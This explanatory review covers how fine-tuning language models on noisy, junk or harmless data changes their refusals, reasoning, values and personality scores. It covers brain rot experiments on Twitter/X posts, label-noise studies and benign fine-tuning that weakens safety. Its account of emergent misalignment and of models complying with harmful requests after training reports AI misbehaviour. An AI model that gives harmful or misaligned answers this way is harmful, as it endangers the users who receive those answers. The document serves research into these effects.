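# Fine-Tuning Language Models on Noisy or Unfiltered Data: Effects on Safety and Behaviour

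## What noisy and unfiltered training data is, and what it can change

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Companies and researchers often fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. The data may come from customer chats, forum threads, social media posts or answers scraped from the web, and often nobody has read most of it. Noisy data contains errors, such as wrong answers, wrong labels, typing mistakes and fragments. Unfiltered data is text kept exactly as it was collected, including the toxic, crude, false and trivial parts.

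Fine-tuning on noisy or unfiltered data can change more than a model's skill at the intended task. A model that used to decline requests for weapon instructions may start to answer them. It may also ramble, endorse things its developer trained it not to endorse, or give nearly the same answer every time.

### The training methods

In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token across a huge text collection, and training adjusts its parameters (the numerical weights inside the network) to reduce the prediction error (Türkoğlu, *Large Language Models*, 2026). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. *Operationalising the Superficial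 Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 45 billion tokens of post-training for the same family, less than one percent as much.

Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt and the answer the model should give. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative log-probability of that answer. For a prompt $q$ and a target answer of $N$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, give it as follows, averaged over the dataset:

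$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, polite or safe. If the model initially gives a false answer a low probability, training on it will change the weights more than training on a more probable correct answer would.

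Continual pretraining uses the pretraining objective again. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) defines it as updating a pretrained model on new unlabelled text, so there are no prompts or answers and every token is a target. The starting model can be a finished assistant. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on raw text, then ran supervised fine-tuning.

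Preference training uses two answers to each prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen reference model as the baseline.

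LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing resources needed for this kind of training. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 correction needs about 131,000. *LoRA* (2021) reports reducing the number of trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000, which helps explain why so many academic experiments use the method.

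### Kinds of bad data

Data quality has no agreed definition. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, notes that most studies use the term to mean correctness or cleanness, but some include diversity and others treat it separately. When studying effects on behaviour, it helps to sort text into seven kinds according to what is wrong with it.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong content | A medical answer that recommends three times the safe dose of a painkiller |
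| Wrong labels | "The food was terrible and the service was even worse", with the label "positive" |
| Garbled form | The same review with "fodo" for "food" and "wrse" for "worse" |
| Trivial or fragmentary text | A post that consists of "WOW", a hashtag and a link |
| Crude or toxic text | A forum reply that insults the person who asked |
| Odd but harmless text | A correct cooking tip with a joke about excrement in it |
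| Text written by other models | A chatbot's advice to an applicant, with an invented score cutoff |

The restaurant review comes from *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, in which Li and Sen (2026) planted errors in clean datasets. Their set-up also shows that an error's position matters. They put wrong labels in the target, the part the model must learn to produce, and typing and grammar mistakes in the input. Supervised fine-tuning usually counts the loss on answer tokens only, so the model conditions on typos in a prompt without being trained to write them. If wrong labels and typos have different effects in such an experiment, the difference may therefore be partly due to whether the errors are in targets or inputs. This distinction disappears in continual pretraining, where each garbled token is itself a target.

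The share of wrong labels in real data is hard to measure. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran an automatic error finder over five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.44 percent of the samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, about 39 percent in HH-RLHF and nearly 48 percent in SHP. If almost half the choices in SHP really were backwards, the dataset would teach a model next to nothing, so that figure probably includes many close calls. Estimates also depend on the method. In *RLTHF* (2025), a model disagreed with the human choice in 25 percent of HH-RLHF, compared with the 39 percent flagged above. Flipping the labels it disagreed with raised the trained model's win rate against a supervised baseline from 51.0 to 55.7 percent, so at least a good part of the 25 percent were real mistakes.

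Text written by other models can also be factually wrong. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) used an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) to check 40 synthetic training answers. The judge found a clear factual error in 11, or in 16 on a looser count. The sample is small and no human confirmed the verdicts, so the true share could be from about a sixth to a half. Unlike other kinds of noisy data, this text presents its errors in fluent, confident prose, so a filter for spelling or formatting doesn't catch them.

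Fragments are easier to recognise. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of data for code models, lists texts that contain only a web link, repeated copyright notices, spam and unreadable encoded strings. The Olmo 3 pipeline gives an idea of how much such material is on the open web. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and filtered out spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and text that was not in English. This left 38.8 billion documents, a cut of about 85 percent, although the language filter accounts for some of it and text in other languages is not noise in itself. Removing duplicates then reduced the collection to 9.7 billion. A raw scrape used for fine-tuning has been through none of these steps.

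Experiments have found that even odd but harmless text can cause problems when a model is trained on it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists unusual aesthetic preferences and scatological answers among the data that have led to emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour after training on a narrow dataset unrelated to most of that behaviour. A filter that checked examples one at a time for harmful content would let most of these through.

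Real datasets mix these kinds of data. A single forum thread can contain a false claim, an insult, three typos and a reply pasted from a chatbot, so an experiment on forum data cannot by itself show which of them caused the harm.

### What can change, and how researchers score it

The **refusal rate** is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. To measure it, researchers send the model a fixed list of such requests and use a classifier or an LLM judge to sort the answers. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, which has two meanings. In some studies it is the share of requests that the model did not refuse. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports attack success of 94–96 percent alongside refusal rates of 4–6 percent. In other studies it is the share of requests that the model answered harmfully. Suppose a model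 receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 70, answers 18 harmfully, and responds to the other 12 with safe advice or gibberish. Its attack success rate is 30 percent under the first meaning and 18 percent under the second.

A **coherent** answer is intelligible and addresses the question. Domingues and colleagues have LLM judges rate coherence from 0 (nonsense) through 50 (partly meaningful but rambling) to 100 (clear), and treat answers above 50 as coherent. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) uses perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is according to a second model, here the old and small GPT-2. Perplexity takes little compute, but it doesn't measure whether a fluent answer addresses the question.

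**Values** here means what a model's answers endorse or recommend: whether they flatter the user, deceive, discriminate, or speak of humans with contempt. Researchers usually measure this by asking the model open questions and having an LLM judge score the answers for alignment, although such judges have known problems. Domingues and colleagues use a scale on which 100 is full alignment and anything below 30 counts as misaligned. They score eight behaviours separately, because two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. Other researchers give the model a personality questionnaire.

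**Output diversity** is how much a model's answers differ, either to the same prompt or to different prompts. Researchers usually measure it by sampling many answers and computing the share of distinct word sequences, or the average similarity in meaning between pairs of answers.

These scores depend on one another. A model that has lost the ability to write sentences will also stop writing refusals, so counting missing refusals would misclassify its incoherence as a safety failure. Domingues and colleagues therefore discard incoherent answers before they compute any rate of misbehaviour. They keep refusals in the count for dangerous content, where refusing is the right outcome, but drop them for factual errors, because a refusal contains no claim to check.

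### Why the comparison needs three models

Suppose a model responds harmfully to 5 percent of harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on clean data raises the rate to 12 percent, while the same fine-tuning on noisy data raises it to 20 percent. The noisy model is 15 points worse than the original, but 7 of those points also appear after clean training, so the noise accounts for the other 8.

The comparison needs all three models. Without the clean-trained one, a researcher would wrongly attribute all 15 points to the noise. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals too, as Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) warned. Without the original, the researcher would correctly attribute 8 points to the noise but miss that clean training had already more than doubled the rate.

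In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of Llama 3 8B Instruct on posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk in two ways, as short and very popular posts and as posts with superficial topics or an attention-seeking style, and built a control set for each definition. The table gives the resulting risk scores on AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, where higher is worse.

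| Definition of junk | Original | Control | Junk | Total rise | Rise beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and popular | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 27.4 | 20.8 |
| Superficial or attention-seeking | 61.4 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 23.0 | 0.6 |

Compared only with the original model, models trained on either definition of junk look almost equally dangerous, but the controls show that the definitions differ. For short and popular posts, most of the rise appeared only after training on junk. Nearly all of the rise for superficial posts also appeared after training on posts that GPT-4o-mini had rated as high quality. Even the remaining difference of 0.6 is somewhat doubtful, because a half-and-half mixture of superficial and high-quality posts scored 89.6, worse than pure junk.

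The subtraction isolates the effect of the noise only if the control is matched, meaning that it gets the same amount and kind of training as the noisy model, with the same settings. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that many claims about which data cause the most misalignment overlook simple training parameters such as the learning rate. A control trained at a lower learning rate than the noisy model would make the noise look more harmful than it is. Domingues and colleagues use closely matched controls. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, the control has the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones, and is trained with the same configuration and random seed.

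A control can also isolate one feature of the data. The first study of emergent misalignment fine-tuned models on insecure code and got harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the study had two controls, one with secure code and one with insecure code that the prompts framed as educational, and that neither showed the effect. The educational control is more informative because it shows that insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect and that the code's apparent purpose mattered.

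The remaining difficulty is that results vary by chance. Li and Sen trained Llama-2 7B to classify reviews with 40 percent of the labels flipped, then repeated the run with three more random seeds, which change things like the order of the examples. The repeats scored 95.7, 83.5 and 27.2 percent accuracy, against roughly 94 percent for clean training, so the same noise could look harmless or severely damaging depending on the seed. A gap of 8 points between one clean run and one noisy run is weak evidence of the noise's effect until repeated runs show how much scores vary by chance.

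## Experiments with junk social media posts and garbled text

The risk scores for Llama 3 8B above come from an experiment by Xing and colleagues on what they call LLM brain rot. They hypothesize that further training on trivial web text does lasting damage to a language model's abilities. The name comes from a popular term for the supposed mental effects of too much trivial online content. The study first appeared in October 2025, and a revision from October 2026 added several control experiments, some of which change how to interpret the main result.

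### How the brain rot experiment worked

Xing and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct and three Alibaba Qwen models: Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct. They first continued pretraining each model on 1.22 million tokens of Twitter/X posts, making three passes and updating every parameter. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, because training on the posts had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. The baseline models had the same Alpaca training but were not trained on the posts, so the study's "original" scores are not quite those of the released models.

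The first definition of junk uses only a post's length and popularity. A junk post has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total, while a control post has more than 100 tokens and a total of at most 500. For the second definition, GPT-4o-mini labelled a post as junk if it contained things like conspiracy theories, exaggerated claims, clickbait or boastful lifestyle content, and as high-quality if it was accurate and thoughtful. These labels matched human judgements 76 percent of the time.

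Four tests matter most here. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice questions on grade-school science, and the researchers ran it both with and without an instruction to think step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information scattered through a long text, here 4,096 tokens. For AdvBench, GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings so that the worst score is 100. A rise of 20 points therefore means that the answers were more harmful on average, not that the model complied with 20 percent more requests. TRAIT is a multiple-choice personality questionnaire.

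### What happened as the share of junk rose

Xing and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of junk and control posts, keeping the total amount of text the same. The table gives the scores for Llama 3 8B under the first definition of junk (short, popular posts).

| Test | Original | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
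| RULER, all tasks | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| RULER, extracting common words | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| RULER, tracking variables | 98.3 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 59.4 | 60.7 | 22.4 |
| AdvBench risk (higher is worse) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

Reasoning scores fell steadily as the share of junk rose, with about half of the loss coming between 80 and 100 percent junk. At 20 percent, junk made almost no difference to any of these scores. The safety score seems to have worsened abruptly, with no change up to 20 percent junk and all of the damage present by 50 percent.

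That last pattern is uncertain, though, because the paper gives two sets of scores for these mixtures. The table above uses the appendix scores, which also agree with the newer control experiments. The body of the paper gives the same scores for pure junk but different ones for the control and the mixtures. In that version, reasoning and long-context scores fall similarly, starting from 74.9 and 90.5. The AdvBench scores are 77.6, 91.6, 80.2, 88.6 and 88.8 as the share of junk rises, so the worst result is at 20 percent. Using a control score of 77.6 instead of 68.0 also reduces the harm beyond control training from 20.8 points to 11.2. The study therefore supports a dose-response relationship for reasoning and long-context work, but not for safety.

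Under the second definition, which is based on content, reasoning accuracy stayed between 76.6 and 77.6 with up to 80 percent junk, then dropped to 67.7 with pure junk. Apparently, 20 percent high-quality text was enough to prevent the loss. This fits the idea that a model loses a habit, such as writing at length, only when the training text contains almost no examples of it better than the idea that every shallow post does a little damage.

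### Differences between the four models

To combine the four models, Xing and colleagues used Hedges' g, a standardised measure of the difference between two groups. It divides the difference between the group means by the typical spread within the groups, and then shrinks the result a little to correct for small samples:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

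Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the mean scores of the junk and control groups, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of models in each, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. With four models in each group, the correction is about 0.87. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Xing and colleagues treat anything above 0.3 as a non-trivial effect, and report effects above that level for both kinds of junk on reasoning and long-context tasks.

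The next table gives each model's score after control training and after training on short, popular junk.

| Model | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 | 39.7 → 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0 → 83.5 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 43.2 → 44.4 | 0.3 → 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.1 → 31.4 | 67.8 → 47.6 | 71.2 → 88.0 | 4.4 → 12.2 |
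| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 93.3 | 39.0 → 46.4 | 0.8 → 2.1 |

On ARC-Challenge with reasoning, the mean falls from 72.1 to 64.6. The standard deviation is about 25, because the smallest Qwen model scores in the thirties and Qwen3 scores around 90. This gives a g of about 0.26, just short of the 0.3 threshold, even though all four models got worse. The same calculation gives about 0.56 for RULER and 0.48 for AdvBench. This makes g a poor measure of whether junk has a reliable effect, because its denominator mostly reflects how much the models differed to begin with. The individual rows are more informative, and they show an effect that is consistent in direction but depends heavily on the model in size. For example, training on junk raised the AdvBench risk of Qwen2.5 7B by only 1.2 points.

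The personality scores vary even more. The large rise in psychopathy occurred only in Llama 3 8B, although Fortune (2025) reported that junk training had brought out the darkest traits in language models, including more psychopathy and narcissism. Llama's psychopathy score was 2.2 originally, 39.7 after training on control posts and 75.7 after junk, so about half of the rise came from control training. Its narcissism score was 33.5 originally, 21.9 after control training and 47.0 after junk. Relative to control, narcissism rose in two of the Qwen models and fell slightly in the third. Junk also made Llama's answers more extraverted and, under the second definition, more agreeable.

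The tone of the posts may explain some of this. Classifiers gave the short, popular posts an average negative-sentiment score of 0.175, compared with 0.058 for the control posts, and detected more anger and more use of "I" and "me". Xing and colleagues present these differences only as possible causes because they didn't vary tone separately from length and popularity. The test also relies on questionnaire answers, which are only indirect evidence of how a model would treat a user.

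### Skipped reasoning

Xing and colleagues attribute most of the lost accuracy to "thought-skipping". They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the wrong answers on ARC-Challenge into five types. Three count as thought-skipping: the model answers without reasoning, reasons without first making a plan, or makes a plan and skips some of its steps. The other two are faulty logic and factual errors.

After Llama 3 8B was trained on short, popular junk posts, 84 percent of its wrong answers contained no reasoning. However, the figure was above 70 percent for every version of the model, including the one not trained on any posts. The versions differed mainly in how many questions they got wrong. The junk model failed 501 of 1,172 questions, and the control model failed about 330.

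Junk data lowered accuracy more when the prompt told the model to think step by step. With that instruction, the junk model scored 14.9 points below the control model. Without it, the gap was 4.6 points (41.6 against 46.2). The instruction raised the control model's accuracy by about 26 points but the junk model's by less than 16, so much of the damage seems to come from the junk model leaving out written reasoning. This can't explain the 4.6-point gap, because that version of the test involves no written reasoning.

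Training on data without junk can also cause this kind of loss. In *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025), researchers added answers without reasoning to the training data of Qwen3-8B. The average length of its solutions to AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 7,961 to 1,642, and its accuracy fell from 76.6 to 43.3 percent. On GSM8K, a set of much easier word problems, accuracy fell only from 93.0 to 90.3 percent. Accuracy dropped noticeably even when answers without reasoning made up 1 percent of the data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the form of an answer more directly than training on raw posts does, which may be why 1 percent had an effect here while 20 percent junk had almost none on Llama. Still, the result suggests that short training texts can shorten a model's reasoning whatever they are about.

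Xing and colleagues tested whether reminding the junk model to reason would restore its accuracy, as it should if the model had only lost the habit. They showed the model a critique of its answer and asked for a revision. When the model wrote its own critiques, it skipped fewer steps but made even more mistakes. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, the model improved over several rounds, and after six its rate of thought-skipping was close to the original model's. This doesn't show that its reasoning ability was still intact, because GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical errors and so supplied part of the answer.

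### Length, popularity and the choice of control

The first definition of junk combines length and popularity, so Xing and colleagues also tested each property alone. To test length, they compared posts under 30 tokens with posts over 100, regardless of popularity. To test popularity, they compared posts with popularity above 500 to posts with no engagement.

| Property | Reasoning accuracy lost | RULER score lost | AdvBench risk, control → junk |
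|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10.0 | 16.9 | 61.2 → 89.8 |
| Popular | 16.6 | 13.7 | 64.8 → 71.2 |
| Short and popular | 17.6 | 19.5 | 77.6 → 88.8 |

Short posts account for most of the loss of safety, while popular posts account for more of the loss in reasoning than short ones do. The effect of popularity is surprising because the model never sees how many likes a post received. Popularity must correlate with some feature of the text, but the study doesn't establish which. Vocabulary and duplication seem unlikely explanations, since the share of distinct words is nearly the same in the junk and control sets, and the control set contains more exact duplicates (14.1 percent, against 5.1 percent for junk).

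The model also failed differently when its training posts were popular as well as short. It gave no reasoning in 75 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 30 percent in the same analysis for the model trained on short posts alone. (The 75 percent is lower than the 84 percent above, so GPT-4o-mini's sorting of the wrong answers evidently isn't very stable.) The model trained on short posts alone more often reasoned without a plan or got a fact wrong.

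Two nearly identical control sets led to quite different AdvBench risk scores, which limits how far the measured effects can be trusted. The controls for "short" and for "short and popular" both contain posts of over 100 tokens, and the second only excludes those with a popularity above 500, a level that fewer than 3 percent of all posts reach. Yet the resulting risk scores are 61.2 and 77.6, and the appendix gives 68.0 for the second set. The 16-point gap is larger than the 6.4-point effect of popularity and the 11.2-point effect of the combined definition. Only the 28.6-point effect of short posts clearly exceeds it.

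A simple mechanism could explain why length matters so much. Xing and colleagues matched the number of tokens in the two sets, but not the number of posts. The junk posts had under 30 tokens each, so the 1.22 million tokens contained more than 40,000 of them, compared with at most about 12,000 control posts of over 100 tokens each. If each post ends with an end-of-text marker, as is usual, the junk model is trained to stop more than three times as often, and is almost never trained to use information from more than a sentence or two back. Both would hurt reasoning and long-context work regardless of what the posts contain.

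The control posts are also unusual, since only 1.3 percent of posts in the source collection are longer than 100 tokens. The revised paper therefore adds two more comparisons for Llama 3 8B, with the same amount of text and the same training. One uses C4, a widely used collection of filtered web pages, and the other uses randomly chosen Twitter/X posts.

| Further training on | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
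|---|---|---|---|
| No posts | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, less popular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web pages from C4 did about half as much damage to reasoning and safety as training on junk, so a good part of both losses comes from continuing to pretrain a finished assistant on raw text of any kind. The control training on posts that GPT-4o-mini had rated as high quality supports this, since it raised the risk to 83.8. Junk badly harmed long-context ability while C4 barely did, which is strong evidence that the junk itself caused that loss.

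The result for random posts is the most useful for anyone deciding whether to train on a raw scrape. These posts were not selected for being bad, yet training on them raised the risk score by 21.7 points, about four-fifths of the rise from pure junk. Half of all posts in the collection have 30 tokens or fewer, but hardly any are popular, which again suggests that shortness matters more than virality for safety.

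### Training settings and repair

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, made more difference than the choice of posts. At the study's standard rate, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0 on RULER after training on junk posts and 89.7 after training on control posts. At a rate ten times higher, it scored 11.6 and 40.3, so control posts at the high rate did far more harm than junk at the standard rate. At a rate ten times lower, the scores were 87.6 and 91.9, but the model also learned less from the posts. Its prediction loss fell from 4.57 to only 3.03, compared with 2.20 at the highest rate. The number of passes over the posts mattered much less, as the junk model's score had already dropped to 72.3 after one pass.

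Using a larger model didn't clearly reduce the damage. After training on junk posts, Llama 3 70B Instruct lost about 5 points on ARC-Challenge when answering without reasoning, slightly less than the 8B model's 5.9-point drop from its own baseline. The 70B model had no control run, so some of its loss may not have been caused by the junk posts.

Xing and colleagues then tried to undo the damage to Llama 3 8B by increasing the Alpaca training from 5,000 examples to the full 50,000, which contain 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Long-context ability recovered most, with the model's gap to the original on RULER shrinking from 22.9 points to 9. On AdvBench the gap shrank from 27.4 to 17.4. Reasoning hardly recovered, with the gap going from 20.0 to 17.3. Further pretraining on up to 1.2 million tokens of control posts worked less well than the instruction examples.

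The effect of the first 5,000 Alpaca examples helps explain the good recovery on RULER. After training on the posts alone, the junk model scored 29.6 and the control model 80.7. The 5,000 examples raised those scores to 71.8 and 90.9. Much of the apparent loss of long-context ability was therefore a failure to follow the test's instructions, which training on instruction examples can fix.

The paper concludes that brain rot is deeply internalised and that existing instruction tuning can't remove it. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The remaining gaps are measured against the original model, but the control model also scored below the original, by 5.1 points on reasoning and 4.2 on RULER. Some of what remained after repair was therefore probably an effect of continued pretraining in general. Alpaca was also poorly suited to restoring reasoning, since most of its answers are short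 and few work through a problem step by step. A fairer test would use long worked solutions for reasoning and examples of refusals for safety. The experiment does show that a simple, generic repair isn't enough, even when it uses several times as much text as the junk itself.

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. All the posts come from one platform, and Xing and colleagues caution against extending the results to platforms like Reddit, where people write longer arguments in threads. If the posts' short length is the main cause of the safety loss, forum threads might do less harm than tweets, though they have other problems, such as insults and false claims.

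### Typing mistakes, grammar mistakes and wrong labels

Li and Sen added one kind of error at a time to clean datasets, whereas social media posts are short, crude, ungrammatical and sometimes false all at once. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which covers five models (GPT-2, Qwen2, Qwen2.5-Instruct, Llama-2 and Gemma 3) and four tasks, wrong labels generally did the most harm. The scores below come from the April 2026 preprint, which covers three of the models on three tasks: classifying reviews as positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French.

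The researchers corrupted 20, 30 or 40 percent of the training examples. To create wrong labels, they flipped the verdict on a review, replaced the answer to a question with the answer to another, or replaced a translation with an unrelated sentence. To create typing mistakes, they changed one character in about a tenth of the input words. To create grammar mistakes, they made fixed substitutions such as "is" for "are" and "a" for "an". They then tested all the models on the same clean data. The table shows results with 40 percent of the examples corrupted, measured by accuracy for reviews, word overlap with the correct answer for questions, and similarity to a reference translation (BLEU) for translation.

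| Task and model | Clean | Wrong labels | Typing mistakes | Grammar mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Reviews, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 7B | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 7B | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
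| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 7B | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong labels lowered scores the most in every row, although the losses in translation were small for the two larger models. Typing and grammar mistakes mostly changed the scores by a point or less.

The scores in Li and Sen's preprint don't support its description of typing noise as mostly improving accuracy, or its suggestion that typing mistakes may help by making the model more robust. Across all three noise levels, the model trained on typing noise beat the clean one in 12 of 27 comparisons. For grammar noise it was 16 of 27. Together that is 28 of 54, about what chance would give. The most striking gain, 8.5 points for GPT-2 on questions, appears at 40 percent noise but not at 20 or 30. The one consistent pattern is Qwen2-0.5B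 on questions, where all six noisy models beat the clean one by 1.6 to 2.7 points. The safer reading is that these mistakes had little effect on accuracy.

Wrong labels may have done more harm than typing mistakes partly because the wrong labels were in the targets, while the typing mistakes were in the inputs. Li and Sen cite earlier work on machine translation in which errors in the reference translations did substantially more harm than errors in the source sentences. So the experiment doesn't show whether a model would be equally unaffected by garbled text that it had to predict, as in continual pretraining.

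*Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) describes GPT-2 models pretrained from scratch on data that included random noise. Even when noise made up 20 percent of the data, the prediction loss rose by only about 1 percent. This is perhaps unsurprising, since random text contains no patterns that a model could carry over into its ordinary writing, unlike short tweets, which contain many, including how soon to stop. But the study also found that accuracy on later tasks could fall by 1.5 percent even in a model with a lower loss, so a low training loss doesn't rule out harm.

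Li and Sen also examined where in the network the noise had an effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns its input into a new set of numbers called a representation. They compared the clean and noisy models layer by layer using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same examples relative to one another, ignoring rotation or rescaling of the whole arrangement. They also tested how much of the correct answer they could recover from each layer's representation.

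The clean and noisy models diverged in the later layers, which contained most of the information about the answer, and they diverged most after training on wrong labels. They were very similar in the early layers, which contained little of that information. Attention, which determines how much weight each token gives to the others, changed only slightly. The representations also shifted on examples where both models gave the same answer, so a test that counts only final answers will underestimate how much the noise has changed the model. All of these measurements concern task accuracy, and Li and Sen didn't test refusals or values.

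## Experiments with ordinary harmless data, and why refusals weaken

Xing and colleagues found that further training on their control posts, which weren't junk, made Llama 3 8B less safe. Supervised fine-tuning on clean, helpful answers often also makes models less safe. The harm from clean data is the baseline for judging the effect of noise, and it varies greatly between models, datasets and training settings.

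### The first measurements

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure the effect, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, and Meta's open model Llama-2 7B Chat on their own machines. Their harmless datasets were Alpaca, whose answers came from an older OpenAI model, and Dolly, a similar collection from Databricks. They also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions and answers about images. They trained each model for one pass over the data and used Meta's recommended settings for Llama-2.

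The test consisted of 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit. Later studies call it HEx-PHI. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers with the worst rating.

| Model and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
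| Llama-2 7B, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2 7B, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Training on 100 deliberately harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses to 91.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80 percent for Llama-2, so the harmless datasets increased it roughly 15 to 30 percent as much. After training on the harmless data, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally made the damage worse, but extra passes over the data didn't reliably do so.

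### How much the baseline varies

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three newer models with LoRA on 10,000 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly. For two collections of harmful requests, the table shows the share that each model answered harmfully, according to a safety classifier.

| Model | Test | Original | After Alpaca | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DirectHarm4 | 12.8% | 23.8% | 79.0% |
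| Llama 3 8B | HarmBench | 3.5% | 21.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DirectHarm4 | 11.0% | 61.8% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 9.5% | 47.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DirectHarm4 | 9.5% | 61.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HarmBench | 6.5% | 51.5% | 83.5% |

The paper concludes that Alpaca caused a severe loss of safety in Qwen2.5 but no obvious loss in Llama 3. The two models did differ, but "no obvious loss" understates the change in Llama 3, whose rate on HarmBench rose sixfold. Llama 3.1, a close relative of Llama 3, weakened about as much as Qwen2.5. Dolly badly damaged safety in all three models, although it had done less harm than Alpaca in the 2023 experiments. The Dolly scores for Qwen2.5 may be wrong, because the paper also lists the same figures as Llama 3's results under a different condition, and one set is probably a copying mistake.

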